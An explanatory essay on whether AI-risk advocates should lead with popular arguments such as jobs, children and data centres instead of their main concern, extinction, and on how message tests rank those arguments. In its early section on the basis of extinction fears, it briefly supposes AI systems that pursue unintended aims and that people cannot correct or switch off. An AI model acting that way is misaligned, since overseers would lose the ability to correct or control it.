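# Choosing arguments about AI risk for their persuasiveness rather than for one's own reasons

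## What it means to lead with an argument that is not one's main reason

People who want governments to regulate artificial intelligence (AI) point to lost jobs, chatbots that harm children, the power and water that data centres use, terrorists who might make a biological weapon with a model's help, and competition with China. Some of them worry most that advanced AI could kill everyone or permanently take control of the future from humans, but they lead with the other arguments because those win more support. Advocates disagree about whether this is good tactics and whether it is honest.

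John Sherman openly leads with arguments that are not his main reason for worrying about AI. He worked for decades in television and video production and knew nothing about AI until he read a 2023 article in TIME magazine by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing theorist of AI risk. Yudkowsky expected that if anyone built a too-powerful AI under present conditions, everyone would die soon afterwards. Sherman is now president of the AI Risk Network, a non-profit that warns the public about extinction. "My primary concern is x-risk," he told a reporter for *The AI safety movement needs normies*, a 2026 feature in Transformer, an online publication about AI, but "I think we have to take side roads to get to the destination." (X-risk is short for existential risk, which covers extinction and also a permanent loss of human control.) The reporter illustrated the approach with an imaginary family in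 Ohio. The father is uneasy about new AI policies at his office, and a company is building a data centre behind the neighbourhood school. A teenager uses ChatGPT unsupervised, and an older child talks of leaving college to work in construction. Sherman wants the movement to seek out people like these, and he thinks that colleagues who refuse are stuck.

The fear of extinction rests on how companies make AI systems. Engineers train a modern AI model on vast amounts of data instead of writing it rule by rule, and nobody can yet look inside the result and say reliably what it will aim at in a new situation. If such systems outdo people at planning, research and persuasion while aiming at something their makers did not intend, people may be unable to correct them or switch them off. Sherman's group makes the case more bluntly in *The AI Risk Network*, its entry on the non-profit listings site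 Idealist, saying that the companies admit that they have no idea how to control their systems, do not understand how they work, and put their time and money into making them stronger. Anyone who thinks extinction at all likely has an obvious reason to rank it first, since it would be permanent, while a country can recover from a wave of unemployment.

### Four terms and a test

An advocate's *main reason* for a policy is the one whose refutation would most change the advocate's position. The *leading argument* is the one the advocate puts first to a given audience. A *frame* is the aspect of an issue that a message emphasizes, such as jobs, children or national security. *Substitution* means leading with an argument other than the main reason because it persuades better.

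An advocate substitutes another argument for their main reason only if they choose it because it is more persuasive. In *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*, a dialogue between Orpheus and hath, two users of the online forum LessWrong, Orpheus recalls 50 to 70 meetings with the staff of members of Congress in May and June 2023. Some of the staff asked what to do about deepfakes. An advocate who answers that question has not made such a substitution, because the staff raised the topic.

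A person can lead with a different argument before one audience and still state their main reason openly to another. Sherman bills his podcast, The AI Risk Network's *For Humanity*, as "solely about the threat of human extinction", so his listeners know where he stands. The network's episode notes for *My AI Husband* also list job displacement, harm to young people and data centres as "political leverage points".

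An argument is someone's main reason for backing a policy if refuting it would reduce their support more than refuting any other argument would. Asking only whether they would still back the policy can mislead, because a person with two good reasons would still back it after losing either one. In an invented example, an advocate of a law requiring safety testing gives it 80 points for lowering extinction risk, 30 for keeping help with bioweapons from the wrong people and 5 for saving jobs, then subtracts 20 for delay and expense, which leaves 95 in its favour. That total would fall to 65 if someone refuted the bioweapons argument, and to 15 if someone refuted the extinction argument. The advocate would still back the law in either case, but extinction risk is the main reason.

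With the same weights, bioweapons alone (30) would outweigh the costs (20) but jobs alone (5) would not, so bioweapons are a strong secondary reason and jobs are a weak one.

### One policy, argued four ways

Some campaigners already ask for mandatory testing before release. The *US Lobbying Guide* from PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt development of the most powerful AI, gives volunteers a sample request for compulsory evaluations of every system above a certain level of capability. By July 2026 California, New York and Illinois had all passed laws on the most advanced models, but none required an independent evaluation before release, according to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, an essay that a technology founder posted on the Effective Altruism Forum that summer. The advocate with the weights above could ask a legislator for such a law in four ways, which the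 table lists from most to least candid.

| Case | What the advocate tells the legislator | Support left if that argument fails (out of 95) | Would it justify the law on its own? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed vocabulary | Engineers cannot promise that they could switch the next model off | 15 | Yes |
| Strong secondary reason | An untested model might help someone make a pathogen | 65 | Yes |
| Weak reason | Untested models will cost your constituents their jobs | 90 | No |
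| Falsehood | Testing will lower electricity bills near data centres | 95 | No |

A speaker who avoids words such as "superintelligence" but keeps the main reason is not substituting another argument. In PauseAI's sample pitch, which is close to this, the volunteer mentions existential risk outright and then speaks as a parent frightened for a child's future. But new wording can also change the argument. Orpheus introduced the subject to Congressional staff as "global security risks from advanced AI", a phrase that covers terrorists and foreign armies as well as machines beyond human control. A listener who pictures only the terrorists has taken in a different argument, whatever the speaker meant.

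The bioweapons pitch is substitution if the advocate chose it for its appeal, even though the advocate believes it and would want the law on that ground alone. PauseAI recommends finding out what a legislator cares about and matching the argument to it, with job loss for a member whose priority is labour and malicious users for one whose priority is national security. Much real advocacy is probably of this kind. Orpheus did not hide loss of control in those meetings, but included it in a longer list of threats, rarely made it the main point, and on reflection would have stressed it more.

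An advocate who argues for a testing law by warning of job losses may find the argument weak because they doubt that AI will destroy many jobs. They may also be sure that it will, but still think this a poor reason for the law, since a test for dangerous abilities would not protect a clerk whose employer has bought a model that passed.

The electricity pitch is a lie, because this advocate does not believe that testing would affect anyone's bills. An advocate who falsely claims to care only about the bills is also lying, about their motives, even if every figure about the bills is right. Few people defend either kind of lie, and the moral dispute over substitution is mostly about the bioweapons and jobs pitches.

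### Why the question arises

Warnings of extinction reached a wide public in 2023. In March the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems, and Yudkowsky's article in TIME followed within days. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, released a one-sentence statement urging the world to make reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" a priority, along with dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories named in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, both Turing Award winners, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, though Meta's leaders did not sign.

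The organisers meant the statement to help people speak openly about AI risk. They acknowledged in a preamble, quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), that it can be hard to voice concern about the most severe risks. They hoped, according to their announcement, *Statement on AI Extinction*, to bring the subject further into the "Overton window", the range of ideas that people can voice in politics without seeming like cranks. The Center's director, Dan Hendrycks, told the Australian broadcaster ABC that the public "deserves to know what the stakes are" (Vincent, *Tech world warns risk of extinction from AI*).

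Advocates in Washington were often more guarded. Orpheus had helped to draft that statement, yet found that the culture among people working on AI policy there discouraged "high-directness advocacy", by which Orpheus meant trying mainly to convey what one believes rather than what the audience would receive well. Orpheus granted that some people in Washington would lose influence if they were fully direct, but was still surprised by how strong the discouragement was. *AI pause/governance advocacy might be net-negative*, a post from the same year, objects to a more deliberate form of this guardedness. Some strategists wanted to press for AI regulation without mentioning existential risk at all, hoping to slow progress a little and build rules that could later help reduce that risk.

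Since then, the warnings have gained ground with legislators. *The current bottleneck is political will*, a 2026 post by someone who briefs policymakers, counts 40 current members of the US Congress who have publicly discussed loss of control or artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at all kinds of tasks), up from a handful in early 2023.

Salience is how high voters rank an issue among the problems they care about, and few rank AI first. In the Pew Research Center's *As the 2026 Midterms Approach, Economy Is Front and Center*, Daniller, Cerda and colleagues (2026) asked registered voters in July which one issue they most wanted to hear candidates for Congress talk about. Economic issues drew 29%, and AI fell below the 4% needed to appear in the published list. In Gallup's monthly *Most Important Problem* series, no more than 1% of Americans named the advancement of computers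 and technology in any month from March to September 2026. In Echelon Insights' *June 2026 Voter Omnibus Topline* (2026), 1% of voters picked AI as the biggest issue from a list that included it.

All three questions cover only the top of a person's list, though Gallup accepts more than one answer, so issues that people care about moderately score low. In an October AP-NORC survey that let people count several issues as among the most important for their vote, 35% included AI and 85% included the economy, according to EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026). So a fair number of voters care about AI, but very few put it first.

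*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* recommends that advocates talk about concrete, nearby harms instead of extinction, partly because extinction was the least effective topic at moving people to act in a British experiment. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First told Transformer that conversations about extinction will not bring hundreds of people out to a protest, but that jobs, surveillance, children and data centres will.

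The polls alone support less than this. Voters in them rank AI as a whole low on the list, and the polls don't separate its dangers, so they cannot show that a voter unmoved by extinction would rank AI higher after hearing about jobs. The evidence is stronger for data centres. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that large majorities of voters in the November 2026 elections opposed building them in their own community. However, voters who oppose a local data centre do not necessarily support testing the AI systems that run in it.

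### What an outsider can tell

Real advocates are harder to sort into the four cases than invented ones, whose weights are given, because they often hold several reasons at once and may never have weighed them. In the press release for the extinction statement, Hendrycks also named malicious use, misinformation and disempowerment as immediate risks that society has to grapple with. McCoy goes further and treats the popular grievances as "symptoms". He thinks the underlying problem is a set of billionaire investors and executives who answer to nobody and are gathering enormous power, and that people who fear extinction have been fighting the same problem from another angle. For someone who sees it that way, job losses and the risk of extinction have the same cause, and it is not clear that leading with jobs substitutes a different reason for the main one.

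Nobody can tell from a placard about jobs what its holder fears most, because people join the same movement for different reasons. Felix de Simone, PauseAI US's organising director, explained in Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* that the group accepts anyone who worries about AI, for whatever reason, provided they agree with its proposed solutions. One potential recruit, a reader who replied to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, thinks the arguments for extinction are wrong and will not join a movement devoted solely to them, but would join one about the harms that are plainly visible now. Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry* reports that other opponents of the industry regard the extinction warnings as part of the industry's own hype.

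People still guess at the motives behind arguments about AI risk. *How anti-AI propaganda hurts the public*, a critic's essay, warns of a flood of one-sided messages against AI and observes that job loss and harm to children motivate people to act. Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI and DeepMind researcher, raised a related difficulty while criticising his own field's taste for fundraising and back-room deals. He pointed out that an external observer finds it "difficult to know how much to trust stated motivations", especially when they lead to the same results as a deliberate pursuit of power.

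An outsider can compare what an advocate tells different audiences, and can watch whether the advocate stops supporting the policy once someone has answered the leading argument. Neither check is decisive. An advocate who loses the argument about jobs and still supports the policy may have had a different main reason, or may have had several reasons from the start, including jobs. The clearest evidence is an admission like Sherman's, but the people who admit to the practice are presumably those most comfortable with it, so the known cases may not be typical.

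## How message testing ranks arguments

Choosing an argument for its persuasiveness requires knowing which argument persuades better, and experienced people judge that badly. In *Political practitioners poorly predict which messages persuade the public*, Broockman, Kalla and colleagues (2024) measured how far 172 messages on 21 political issues changed people's opinions, then asked 1,524 political professionals to predict the results. The professionals did barely better than chance and not meaningfully better than members of the public, and long experience or expertise in the issue did not help. So an advocate who has a hunch that they should talk about jobs instead of extinction may set aside their main reason without becoming more persuasive. Message tests, which compare how several messages affect an audience, are meant to replace such guesses.

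### From first drafts to a winner

The team running a test first decides whom it wants to persuade and what it wants those people to do, since a message that gets a parent to sign a petition may have little effect on a legislator. Writers then draft several messages for each argument, keeping the length and style similar so that an argument doesn't rank higher just because its messages are better written.

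Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, wrote 18 messages about the dangers of AI, three each on children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. They tested the messages in an online survey of 1,063 Americans over two days in October 2025. To make the sample more representative of the country, they set quotas for different groups and weighted the answers by gender, age, region, education and presidential vote. They then scored each message and averaged the scores by theme.

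That averaging can mislead, because people react to particular sentences, while the team wants to know about arguments. One message about a chatbot therapist lowered the average for the whole mental health theme. Trippenbach and colleagues still concluded that a message's theme matters more than its tactic. Swayable, a company that tests political advertisements, draws almost the opposite conclusion from its own data. It thinks that averages by issue mostly reflect the quality of the ads that campaigns happened to test, and that the best tenth of ads persuade whatever the topic. Swayable sells message testing and so has an interest in that view, but three messages are weak evidence about an argument.

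### Four instruments

Trippenbach and colleagues measured which messages people judge compelling by using best-worst choice, which survey researchers usually call MaxDiff, short for maximum difference scaling. Respondents see a few messages at a time and pick the most and least compelling. In this survey, each person did this 15 times, each time with four messages drawn at random from a set of 18. Two picks from four messages settle five of the six possible pairwise comparisons, leaving open only the order of the middle two, so the method collects a lot of information from few answers. It also prevents people from giving every message top marks, as they can on a rating scale.

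Measuring whether a message changes anyone's mind takes a randomised trial. Researchers randomly assign people to read a message or nothing, ask everyone the same question about the issue, and compare the answers. Broockman and colleagues did this with 23,167 people, divided between groups that saw messages on three issues and a control group that saw none (Yale University, *Political pros no better than public in predicting which messages persuade*, 2024). If 52% of a control group supports a safety-testing law and 55% of the people who read a message about jobs do, the estimated effect of the message is three points. Readers don't have to guess whether the message persuaded them. These trials are expensive because every message needs its own large group of readers.

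In a dial-test focus group, a few dozen people watch a speech or an advertisement and turn a handheld dial up when they like what they hear and down when they don't. Software averages the dials into a line that shows which phrases the group disliked, and a moderator then asks why. The line measures liking from moment to moment, and the group is too small to separate arguments with similar scores. One talkative participant can also sway the discussion. But the discussion can reveal things that the scores don't show. In focus groups that Trippenbach and colleagues describe, people cared a great deal about jobs but rarely connected that worry to politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

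A live advertising test runs competing ads on a platform and counts clicks, sign-ups or donations for each dollar spent. It measures real behaviour by people who don't know they are in a test, but clicks come from a small, unusually keen minority. Platforms also steer each ad towards the users most likely to respond to it, so two ads can reach different people, and the one with more clicks may have had a more receptive audience. A team can avoid this by running a field experiment, in which it randomly chooses which people or districts will see an ad and surveys everyone later. This requires a very large sample because the effects are small.

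### The MaxDiff model

The usual statistical model gives each message i a number uᵢ, its utility, which stands for how compelling people find it. When people see a set of messages, the chance that they pick message i as the best is

P(i is best) = exp(uᵢ) / Σ exp(uₖ),

where the sum runs over all the messages in the set. For the worst pick, the model removes the message already chosen as best and applies the same formula to the rest with the signs reversed, so that exp(−uᵢ) takes the place of exp(uᵢ). *A Best–Worst Measure of Attitudes toward Buying Seabream and Seabass Products*, a study of shoppers in Gran Canaria, models its best and worst picks in this way. A computer then searches for the utilities that make the picks people actually made as probable as possible.

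Suppose four invented messages for a safety-testing law have utilities of 1, 0.5, −0.5 and −1. The exponentials of these utilities are 2.72, 1.65, 0.61 and 0.37, which add up to 5.34, so the top message has a 2.72 / 5.34 = 51% chance of being picked as best. With that message removed, the bottom message has a 55% chance of being picked as worst. The chance of both picks is 0.51 × 0.55, or about 28%.

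| Invented message | Utility | Chance of best pick | Chance of worst pick after "pathogens" wins | Points of support gained if all four persuade | Points gained if none does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An untested model might help someone make a pathogen | 1 | 51% | – | 6 | 0 |
| Untested chatbots might harm children | 0.5 | 31% | 12% | 5 | 0 |
| Untested models might cost people their jobs | −0.5 | 11% | 33% | 3 | 0 |
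| Engineers might be unable to switch the next model off | −1 | 7% | 55% | 2 | 0 |

The MaxDiff results could be identical in the two scenarios shown in the last two columns. Adding 10 to every utility would multiply every exponential by the same amount, which cancels out of the fraction, so the picks don't reveal the overall level of utility. If people are forced to choose among four useless messages, one message will still rank first. In the survey by Trippenbach and colleagues, messages about jobs ranked above messages about extinction, but that ranking alone cannot show whether the jobs messages would persuade anyone new to support a law.

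Software often rescales the utilities into positive scores that add up to 100. A message that scores 51 then looks seven times as good as one that scores 7, but it gains only three times as much support in the table's fifth column and none in the sixth.

*Anchored MaxDiff*, a manual page from the survey software company Sawtooth Software, describes a partial remedy. After each set, respondents also say whether all, some or none of the items shown are important to them, which lets the model place a threshold among the utilities. This brings back some people's tendency to say yes to everything, which MaxDiff was supposed to remove. The threshold also still depends on what people say about the messages, and a respondent can call a message important without changing their mind.

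### Why winners disappoint

A message can rank first in a test and then have little effect in the campaign, partly because people are bad at judging which messages persuade. Across 151 pairs of messages for which researchers had data on both judged and actual persuasiveness, the message that audiences or experts judged more persuasive was actually more persuasive in only 58% of cases, which is not significantly better than chance. This casts doubt on rankings from MaxDiff, focus groups and any survey that asks people to rate messages.

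Randomised trials avoid this problem, but luck can distort their results. Suppose that the true effects of 18 messages have a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, and that a trial measures each with a standard error of 2 points, which would take about 625 readers per message on a yes-or-no question that divides people evenly. The measured effects will then have a standard deviation of √(1² + 2²), or about 2.24 points. If they are normally distributed, the highest of the 18 will on average be 1.82 standard deviations above the mean, so the top-ranked message will seem to beat the average message by 1.82 × 2.24, or about 4.1 points.

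Most of that lead is luck. Real differences between messages account for only 1² / (1² + 2²), or one fifth, of the variance in the measured effects, so the winner's true advantage averages a fifth of 4.1, or about 0.8 points. Choosing the winner is still sensible, since a message picked at random would have no advantage on average, but it is a mistake to expect a 4-point advantage. With 10,000 readers per message, the standard error would fall to 0.5 and the winner's true advantage would rise to about 1.6 points, close to the 1.8 expected from a perfect test. Testing the winner again on new people is cheaper and gives an unbiased estimate of its effect, though it doesn't make the message more persuasive.

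*The effects of short messages encouraging prevention behaviors* reports tests run early in the COVID-19 pandemic. Several messages beat a control message when people rated how persuasive they were. The researchers then tried four messages on separate groups. All four raised people's intentions to take precautions compared with seeing no message, but none consistently beat a standard public health message. One, an appeal to reciprocity, had looked promising but showed no significant effect when the researchers repeated the study about two weeks later under nearly identical conditions. They could not tell whether the earlier result was a fluke or whether Americans had by then made up their minds about the virus.

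### How much testing gains in practice

The best evidence comes from election campaigns. *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) analysed 146 randomised trials that Democratic and other left-leaning campaigns had commissioned from Swayable in 2018 and 2020. The researchers had the complete archive for the kind of ad they studied, so the campaigns could not hold back embarrassing results. Participants watched either one of 617 ads about a candidate or an unrelated public service film, then said how likely they were to vote for the candidate.

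| Elections | Average effect of an ad on vote choice (points) | Standard deviation of true effects (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 2018, below the presidency | 2.3 | 1.4 |
| 2020, below the presidency | 1.2 | 0.5 |
| 2020, presidential | 0.8 | 0.3 |

The 1.4 figure comes from the published errata; the article's text had 1.5. Overall, the standard deviation of the ads' effects was about half the size of the average effect. The best of five such ads lies on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, so a campaign that could identify it without error would do nearly 60% better than one that picked at random. Real tests contain error, so the gain is smaller. Even so, Hewitt and colleagues' simulations suggest that a campaign with a media budget of between $500,000 and $5 million should spend more than a tenth of it on testing.

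They also looked for general rules, such as whether negative ads, new facts or testimonials work better. Of 39 comparisons, only one held up across elections, and it concerned how favourably people viewed the candidate, not how they would vote. O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021), in *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, reached a similar conclusion from 30 earlier meta-analyses. Choosing one way of writing a message over another typically made a small difference (a correlation of about 0.10), and the range of effects to expect in a new study usually included zero and the opposite result. The argument about AI that tests best could likewise change with the news, though there is some evidence that rankings last for months. When Hewitt and colleagues reanalysed trials of policy ads that researchers had repeated after half a year, the ads that did better the first time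 tended to do better again.

Hewitt and colleagues estimate that an ad's effect in a survey is about 100 times its effect in the field, so a 1.5-point effect in a survey would be 0.015 points in the field. The relative gain from testing stays the same only if strong and weak ads shrink in the same proportion. Hewitt and colleagues assume they do, but as far as they know, nobody has checked. Kalla and Broockman reviewed 49 field experiments and found that contact from campaigns almost never persuaded meaningful numbers of voters in general elections between a Republican and a Democrat. Views on AI regulation are probably less settled than party loyalties, so persuasion may be easier there. But a small non-profit that cannot reach many people will gain little from knowing which message is best.

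Testing can also show whether different people need different arguments. MIT News' *Study: Microtargeting works, just not the way people think* describes an experiment by Tappin, Wittenberg and colleagues (2023). They first tested many video ads for two policies, an immigration bill and a universal basic income, on more than 23,000 people. Then they showed over 5,000 others the best ad from the first round, an ad chosen at random, an ad that a computer model had matched to the viewer, or no ad. Matching on a single trait, such as party affiliation, was up to 70% more persuasive than showing everyone the best ad, while matching on several traits added nothing. The benefit varied a lot between the two policies and was smaller in a second experiment on a less common kind of campaign.

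Later results are less favourable to tailoring. In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, messages that GPT-4 tailored to readers' politics and demographics persuaded no better than its best untailored message. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* likewise found no clear advantage for customised messages over a single generic one, which shifted attitudes by a few points. These experiments give only modest support to PauseAI's advice to match the argument to each legislator's priorities. However, none of them tested legislators, and a legislator's priorities are a much better guide to which argument will persuade them than a stranger's age and party are.

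### What a standard test leaves out

In most tests, researchers question people within minutes of showing them the message, when its effect is likely to be strongest. But a legislature may take a year to vote on a bill. To learn whether the effect lasts, researchers have to survey the same people again weeks later, which costs more, and some of those people do not respond.

Most tests don't show people a rebuttal to the message. *Communicating the effectiveness and ineffectiveness of government policies*, a review of experiments, found that evidence that a policy does not work lowers support for it about as much as evidence that it works raises support. An argument can be popular but easy to rebut, which might be true of the claim that a safety-testing law would save clerks' jobs.

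A message's rank depends as much on the question the survey asks afterward as on the message itself. Trippenbach and colleagues wanted to know what would make people act, for instance by signing a petition, but someone moved by a message about jobs might sign a petition for retraining grants. For example, a jobs message might raise support for "regulating AI" by 5 points and support for a safety-testing law by 1, while a message about losing control of AI might raise them by 2 and 3. The jobs message would then rank higher if the survey asked about regulation in general, but lower if it asked about the law the advocate wants.

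People in a typical test also read a few unattributed sentences, and they never learn that the speaker has another reason or chose these words because they scored well. Advocates go back to the same legislators and journalists for years, and some of those people will find out. To measure the effect on trust, researchers would need another group of respondents who read the winning message and then learn the speaker's main reason before they answer.

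## What tests of AI risk messages have found

Extinction came last in both experiments that compared it with a range of other dangers from AI. Job losses came first in an American survey, but in a British trial they were well behind harm to the environment, which came first.

### The American survey

In the American survey, a MaxDiff test by Trippenbach and colleagues, messages about jobs scored highest on average among the six themes, and those about children came second. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well. People picked the messages on inequality, mental health and existential risk as least compelling more often than as most compelling, and existential risk scored lowest. The three messages about children scored more alike than those on any other theme, so clumsy wording does less harm to an advocate who talks about children.

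The abstract calls existential risk the worst theme "across all demographics", which overstates the result. Existential risk came last or second to last in most groups, but fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24. Inequality did best among people aged 25 to 34, and weapons of mass destruction among the oldest respondents and people who had voted for Donald Trump.

Each message appeared about 3,500 times, so the survey ranks these 18 sentences quite precisely. It ranks the themes much less precisely because each has only three sentences. For example, people picked two of the three mental health messages as best about as often as worst. Without the third, about a chatbot therapist whose user came to doubt what was real, the theme would have ranked above inequality.

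A hypothetical example shows how much wording can matter. Suppose that wording alone makes the scores of messages on the same theme vary with a standard deviation of 10 points. The average of three such messages then has a standard deviation of 10/√3, or 5.8 points, and the gap between two equally good themes has a standard deviation of 5.8 × √2, or 8.2 points. Recruiting more people would not reduce that figure, but writing 12 messages per theme instead of three would halve it. Extinction may really be the weakest theme, and its low rank in so many groups suggests that the result was not an accident of who was sampled. But every group saw the same three sentences about extinction, so if those sentences were poor, every group would have rated them low.

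Trippenbach and colleagues suggest three psychological reasons why messages about extinction did poorly. One is terror management theory, the idea that people avoid reminders of death and may dismiss an alarming message to protect themselves. People also underestimate how fast compounding growth is, so a story in which AI systems build ever better AI systems sounds unrealistic to them. Finally, people engage more readily with things they can connect to their own lives, and a machine takeover is hard to connect to because it has no precedent.

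Trippenbach and colleagues concede that they inferred all this from research on other subjects and have no experiment on AI messages. The fear-of-death explanation fits their own evidence poorly, because messages about weapons of mass destruction also bring death to mind and those scored better. Google searches for "AI suicide" jumped in August 2025 after news coverage of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide after conversations with a chatbot. Searches for "AI regulation", which had been close to zero for years, rose at about the same time, while searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low. So people do pay attention to some stories about death, but they also search for whatever is in the news, and Trippenbach and colleagues treat the search figures only as an illustration.

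A personal connection explains these results better, since any parent can picture losing a child. Trippenbach and colleagues use this idea to answer a counterexample, the 1983 television film *The Day After*, which moved public opinion by depicting a nuclear war that nobody had lived through. They point out that its viewers had seen pictures of Hiroshima, and that many remembered bombed cities from the Second World War. By this explanation, extinction warnings are weak because people have seen nothing like extinction, and they could become stronger if AI systems started to misbehave in public.

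### The British trial

Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies social movements, tested 11 arguments on 3,467 British adults in a randomised trial published in March 2026. The lab preregistered the trial, which means it recorded its plans before collecting data. People read about a harm from AI, and the lab then measured how willing they were to act. On an index combining the results, environmental harms scored 100, job losses 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14, the lowest score.

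ZNetwork's *The Data Center Fight Is Going Global*, which contains the lab's own account of the trial, adds that anger was the emotion most strongly associated with willingness to act, ahead of fear and anxiety. This correlation does not show that making people angrier would get more of them to act, but it could explain extinction's low score if people who read about extinction mostly feel afraid or helpless.

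An index like this shows the order of the arguments better than the size of the gaps between them. In an invented example, 24% of people who read nothing sign a petition, compared with 25% of those who read about extinction and 30% of those who read about the environment. On an index that runs from 0 for reading nothing to 100 for the best argument, extinction would score 17. It would look nearly useless beside the environment, although the gap was five signatures per hundred people. An advocate can't tell how worrying the lab's score of 14 is without knowing how many people each argument persuaded.

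Over a quarter of participants signed a real petition for AI regulation by the end of the study, so the trial recorded some behaviour as well as intentions. That figure combines all the arguments, so it does not show which ones produced the signatures. If the lab gave each person one argument and divided people evenly, about 315 people read each one. The difference in signing rates between two arguments would then have a margin of error of about 7 percentage points. A trial of this size can detect a large gap between the best and worst arguments, but the order of those in the middle could easily change if the lab ran it again.

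The news may also have affected the results. Participants expressed much more anger about child safety in their written answers during the week when a scandal over fake nude images made with the chatbot Grok was at its peak.

The lab has an interest in the winning argument. In a funding application on Manifund, a website where donors support projects, its director listed the Climate Emergency Fund as a recent funder. ZNetwork reports that the fund has put more than a third of its 2026 grants into groups organising around data centres and AI. The same article urges climate campaigners and their donors to take up the fight against data centres. Preregistration makes it harder to bias an analysis towards a welcome answer, but a writer may still do a better job with whichever message, environmental or extinction, they find more convincing.

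### Why jobs led only one of the two

| Argument | Place in the American survey (six themes) | Score in the British trial (11 arguments) |
|---|---|---|
| Environmental harm | Not tested | 100 |
| Job losses | First | 58 |
| Damage to relationships | Not tested | 38 |
| Extinction | Last | 14 |

The results differ partly because the teams tested different messages. The American study did not include an environmental message, and jobs might have come second if it had. The message about jobs did better than the one about extinction in both studies. The studies also took place in different countries, a few months apart.

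The rest of the disagreement probably arises because people can find a message compelling without acting on it. The Americans only had to choose between messages. Trippenbach and colleagues' focus groups rarely saw job losses as a political matter, which suggests why an argument can cause more concern than others but get fewer signatures.

Suppose a message about jobs worries 60 out of 100 readers, and one in five of those worried readers think a petition could help. That gives 12 signatures. If a message about a data centre worries only 40 out of 100 readers, but half of them think a petition could help, it gets 20. The jobs message would be rated more compelling in a survey but would get fewer signatures.

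People who oppose a data centre have an obvious way to act. Each one needs planning and zoning approval, and often a water permit, which local officials can refuse. ZNetwork reports that Seattle adopted a moratorium after residents sent the city council more than 96,000 emails. A clerk who expects to lose work to software in three years has no comparable decision to oppose.

Boffa, Levi and colleagues (2026) describe the same gap between worry and politics on a larger scale. They surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy and found widespread pessimism about AI's effect on the labour market. They set out to explain why AI has nonetheless not become a strongly polarising political issue in advanced democracies.

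Polls of people's concerns can mislead in other cases too. In a survey of about 10,000 people in five countries, which Trippenbach and colleagues draw on, 60% were concerned about AI's effect on relationships and 57% about its effect on jobs. In the British trial, messages about jobs did much better than messages about relationships. The difference in the poll is small, and the poll and the trial covered different countries, but the poll gave campaigners no reason to expect the trial's result.

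Climate campaigners have had the same problem with wording. LSE's *How climate movements can use social media* describes a test of Facebook ads in which messages that urged people to act did better than polite requests, although focus groups had said they preferred the polite ones. Hackenburg (2026), writing about persuasion by AI systems, warns more generally that findings about attitudes may be a poor guide to behaviour. The British trial, despite its opaque index, is therefore more useful than the American survey for a campaign that needs signatures or letters. The survey may be good enough for a campaign that only needs voters to agree when a candidate mentions AI.

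### Arguments for extinction risk on their own

The argument that ranks last in a comparison may still persuade people. A few studies have looked at how people respond to the case for extinction risk when they hear no competing arguments.

AI Impacts, a research group, tested arguments about AI risk in 2024 with four informal polls of about 570 Americans in all. It asked how likely very advanced AI was to cause human extinction or substantially disempower humanity, showed each person one of eleven arguments, and asked again. People's initial estimates were fairly high, with an average of 24% and a median of 11%. In the main poll, of 500 people, 20% raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% did not change it. The average rise was about 1.3 percentage points.

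The effect is small, and its direction is uncertain. Roughly 100 people moved up and 75 moved down. If each of the 175 had been equally likely to move either way, a gap at least that large would occur about 7% of the time.

One of the eleven arguments was a decoy. AI Impacts introduced it as an argument that AI might threaten humanity, but it argued only that AI might contribute a lot to making music. People rated it the third most compelling, although it ranked third from last at raising their estimates. This result is another reason to distrust surveys that ask people which messages they find compelling, including the American one that put extinction last.

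Counterarguments made a much larger difference. In the first poll, each argument came with a list of objections, and 21 people lowered their estimates while only 7 raised them. A split that uneven would occur by chance about 1% of the time. In the polls without objections, estimates rose overall. AI Impacts did not randomly assign people to see the objections, so something else may have differed between the polls, but the objections are the most likely cause. This matters more to a campaign than the 1.3 points do, because an advocate who argues in public that AI could kill everyone will face opponents who have objections ready. Nobody has run the same check on arguments about jobs or data centres, which also have good objections, so the result does not show that arguments about extinction are unusually easy to rebut.

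Each argument had only about 45 readers, so the ranking of the eleven is mostly noise, though parts of it are suggestive. Arguments about familiar human processes getting out of hand, such as people building catastrophic tools or changing the world too fast, raised readers' estimates more than arguments about dangerous new agents. An appeal to expert opinion did worst. It gave 5% as an example of an extinction probability that experts take seriously, but many readers had started well above 5%, so the argument may have reassured them.

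A longer argument presented to a willing audience did much better. In March 2026, a talk at Harvard University presented the case made in Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, followed by a conversation between two speakers and audience questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares the answers 89 attendees gave before and after the event. Their median estimate of the probability that unimpeded AI development would cause extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%. The share who agreed that reducing this risk should be a global priority had little room to grow, and rose from 93% to 96%.

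Attendees who knew little about the subject changed their estimates most, with 60% raising them and nobody lowering them. Among self-described experts, nobody raised their estimate and 20% lowered it. The result shows that some people will change their minds about extinction when they have the time and inclination to listen. This looks encouraging for an advocate who wants to state the main reason openly, because most of the public are also newcomers to the subject. But these attendees had chosen to spend an evening hearing about extinction, and a campaign buying 30-second advertisements cannot count on an audience with that time or inclination. They also answered the second survey straight after a persuasive event, when agreeing may have felt natural, and there was no comparison group.

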